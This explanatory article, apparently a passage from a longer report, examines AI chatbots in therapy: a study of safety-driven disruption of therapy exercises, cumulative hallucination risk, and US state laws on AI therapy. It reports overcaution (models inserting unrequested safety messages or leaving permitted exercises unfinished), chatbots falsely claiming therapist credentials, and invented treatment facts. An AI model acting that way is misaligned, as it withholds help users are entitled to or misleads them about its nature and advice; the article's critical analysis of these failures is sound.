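A second test used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. All four models did well. The researchers then added a statement such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a safety message to 31% of these, compared with 0.7% before, and GPT-OSS-20B more often left the exercise unfinished.

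The paper attributes both patterns to safety training, but it did not test versions of the models without that training. The models may instead have failed to recognise a therapy session. The models that had trouble also differed between treatments. Qwen and Gemini often disrupted exposure therapy but were almost unaffected in the second test, while Sonnet did best in exposure therapy and added the most safety messages in the second. If safety training were the whole explanation, the same models would probably have trouble in both.

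The paper's most dramatic result is that two models' adherence to the treatment fell to zero at moments of imminent risk, but this is based on six moments. The paper also reports inconsistent scores for them, with Sonnet's replies scoring 0.72 for therapeutic appropriateness in one table and 0.33 in another. No clinician judged any reply. The judges agreed poorly on appropriateness (a kappa of 0.272) and no better than chance on false reassurance, one of the harms the paper describes.

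Some of the safety messages were also probably not mistakes. Sonnet usually completed the thought exercise and then asked about the self-harm the client had mentioned. A clinician could reasonably consider that question part of good care, though the paper compares Sonnet's behaviour to a therapist worrying about liability.

The examples still show that a reply can sound safe but be wrong for the treatment. This matters most for a product that claims to deliver a particular therapy. If someone alone at night writes the same words about oncoming traffic to a general chatbot, with no therapist present, calming them may well be the better response. A general chatbot that cannot distinguish these situations should probably send some unnecessary crisis messages rather than risk omitting a necessary one, which could lead to a death.

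### Small rates over many answers

Even a low error rate becomes important when people return to a chatbot night after night. If each answer has a probability q of containing a hallucination, and answers are independent, the probability of at least one hallucination in n answers is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At Ni and colleagues' rate of 6.5%, the probability of at least one failure in ten answers is 1 − 0.935¹⁰, or 49%. At Hussain and colleagues' rate of 1.97%, it is 18%. The last row below uses a hypothetical rate for a much better model.

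| Hallucination rate per answer | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 49% | 97% |
| 1.97% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Independence means that an error in one answer doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. Real conversations probably break this assumption. Once a chatbot has invented a sister for Dana, the sister is part of the conversation history and may come up again. Some people also ask mostly about medication, where models invent more. Both effects concentrate errors in fewer conversations, so fewer people would encounter a hallucination, but those who did would encounter several.

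If 6.5% of answers contain a hallucination, the share of ten-answer conversations with at least one could range from 6.5%, if all the errors fell in the same conversations, to 65%, if no conversation had more than one. Either way, the average is 0.65 hallucinated answers per conversation. The rate may also differ in conversations, because Ni and colleagues measured answers to single questions. It could be higher if a chatbot drifts in a long, emotional conversation, or lower if the chatbot mostly asks short questions, which give it fewer chances to invent anything.

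### Obstacles in working services

Many remedies assume that a developer controls the whole system. On a role-play site, users write the characters, and the company cannot test every description in advance. It could add its own instructions to every character, such as a rule to answer honestly when asked whether it is an AI. In Diep's experiment, a similar instruction increased disclosure, but about a third of responses still did not disclose that they came from an AI.

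When a provider updates its model, a company that has built a service on it has test results only for the old version. An update can improve one behaviour while slightly worsening another, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's mental health and self-harm tests. A confidence threshold or detector fitted to the old model's replies may also stop working properly. The company would have to repeat its tests after each update, including the long conversations that take the most effort to check.

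*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* recommends testing with synthetic therapy sessions because privacy law and research ethics rules restrict the use of real transcripts. Synthetic sessions are safe to share, but they can look more realistic than they are, so a chatbot could pass a test on them and still mishandle real sessions. In an earlier comparison by the same group, real and synthetic exposure sessions were almost equally readable but differed significantly in clinically important features, such as how the therapist monitored distress.

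Some harm appears only after the conversation ends. A client who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may relapse weeks later, and a user who comes to depend on a chatbot may withdraw from friends over several months. Short trials can miss these harms and overstate lasting benefits. The same paper cites an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no substantial effect three months later. It also cites a review in which only 16% of studies with real clients screened for potentially harmful replies.

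### State laws on AI therapy

Several US states have restricted AI therapy by law rather than wait for better remedies. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a list from the maker of a wellbeing app, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. It omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which permits mental health chatbots on conditions such as disclosing that they are AI. There is no federal statute. The state laws prohibit different things, so "ban" describes them only loosely.

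Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling or record-keeping, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. An AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Rhode Island adopted a similar law in June 2026, according to Moen.

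The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits AI providers from representing their systems as therapists, psychiatrists or doctors, or knowingly programming the systems to do so. Providers also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $15,000. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, and they must check the accuracy of any notes or records it helps to produce.

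The Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026) bars companies from offering mental health services through AI unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. The exception for studies is valuable because a ban without it could prevent researchers from finding out whether a product works. Tennessee's law is much narrower. Since 1 July 2026, it has forbidden developers and deployers to advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). People can sue under either law.

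California came close to joining these states. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported in September that the bill's author wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. According to Moen, the bill had been vetoed by late October.

A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which hold continuing personal conversations with users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common themes in twelve states: telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not misrepresenting a chatbot as a licensed professional service. Three of these laws were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York went further in October and restricted how companion chatbots behave towards children, according to the Associated Press' *New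 York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The definitions in such laws will matter a great deal because technology companies are trying to get them written to exempt some of their main products, as McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

Critics object that bans could also keep useful treatment from people, as Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues about Nevada's ban. The concern has some basis, since a 2025 trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 participants found significant reductions in symptoms. A ban on products marketed as therapy may also push people towards general chatbots, which have had less clinical testing. Supporters of the bans can reply that short-term results from one carefully supervised product do not justify selling others without evidence.

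### What the laws reach

The Illinois and Nevada statutes both exempt self-help products that do not purport to offer therapy. Neither states how the exemption applies to a general chatbot that gives Dana advice about grief at her request. The advice could count as self-help, or a regulator could argue that the chatbot is providing a service to improve her mental health, which is close to Illinois' definition of therapy.

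A lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar question about existing law. It alleges that ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice that led to a mental health crisis, and that advising him on treatment violated California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Causation may be hard to prove, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are already unwell. The allegation may be broader than the one in the Pennsylvania suit over Emilie, a character that claimed to hold a medical licence, because a chatbot can give harmful treatment advice without claiming to be a doctor.

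The laws fit some failures much better than others:

| Failure | Rules that apply | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot claims to be a therapist | Nevada, Tennessee and companion-chatbot laws | Claims that a user-written character makes without the company's knowledge may fall outside Nevada's wording |
| A therapy product invents a treatment fact | Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont restrict the product | The same error in a general chatbot |
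| A chatbot leaves out a crisis line | Companion-chatbot laws on crisis response | Cases in which the chatbot does not recognise the crisis |
| AI puts invented content in a clinician's notes | Nevada requires a check; Illinois holds the clinician responsible | Errors that the clinician misses |
| A persona drifts in a long conversation | None in the Illinois or Nevada statutes | Drift in any chatbot that remains legal |
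| A simulated client recovers too quickly | None in the Illinois or Nevada statutes, which concern care for real people | Poor training for counsellors |

The statutes are strongest against false credentials, because a regulator can check a licence number in minutes. Hallucination rates and persona drift are much harder for a regulator to check from outside the company, and neither Illinois nor Nevada requires companies to measure them.
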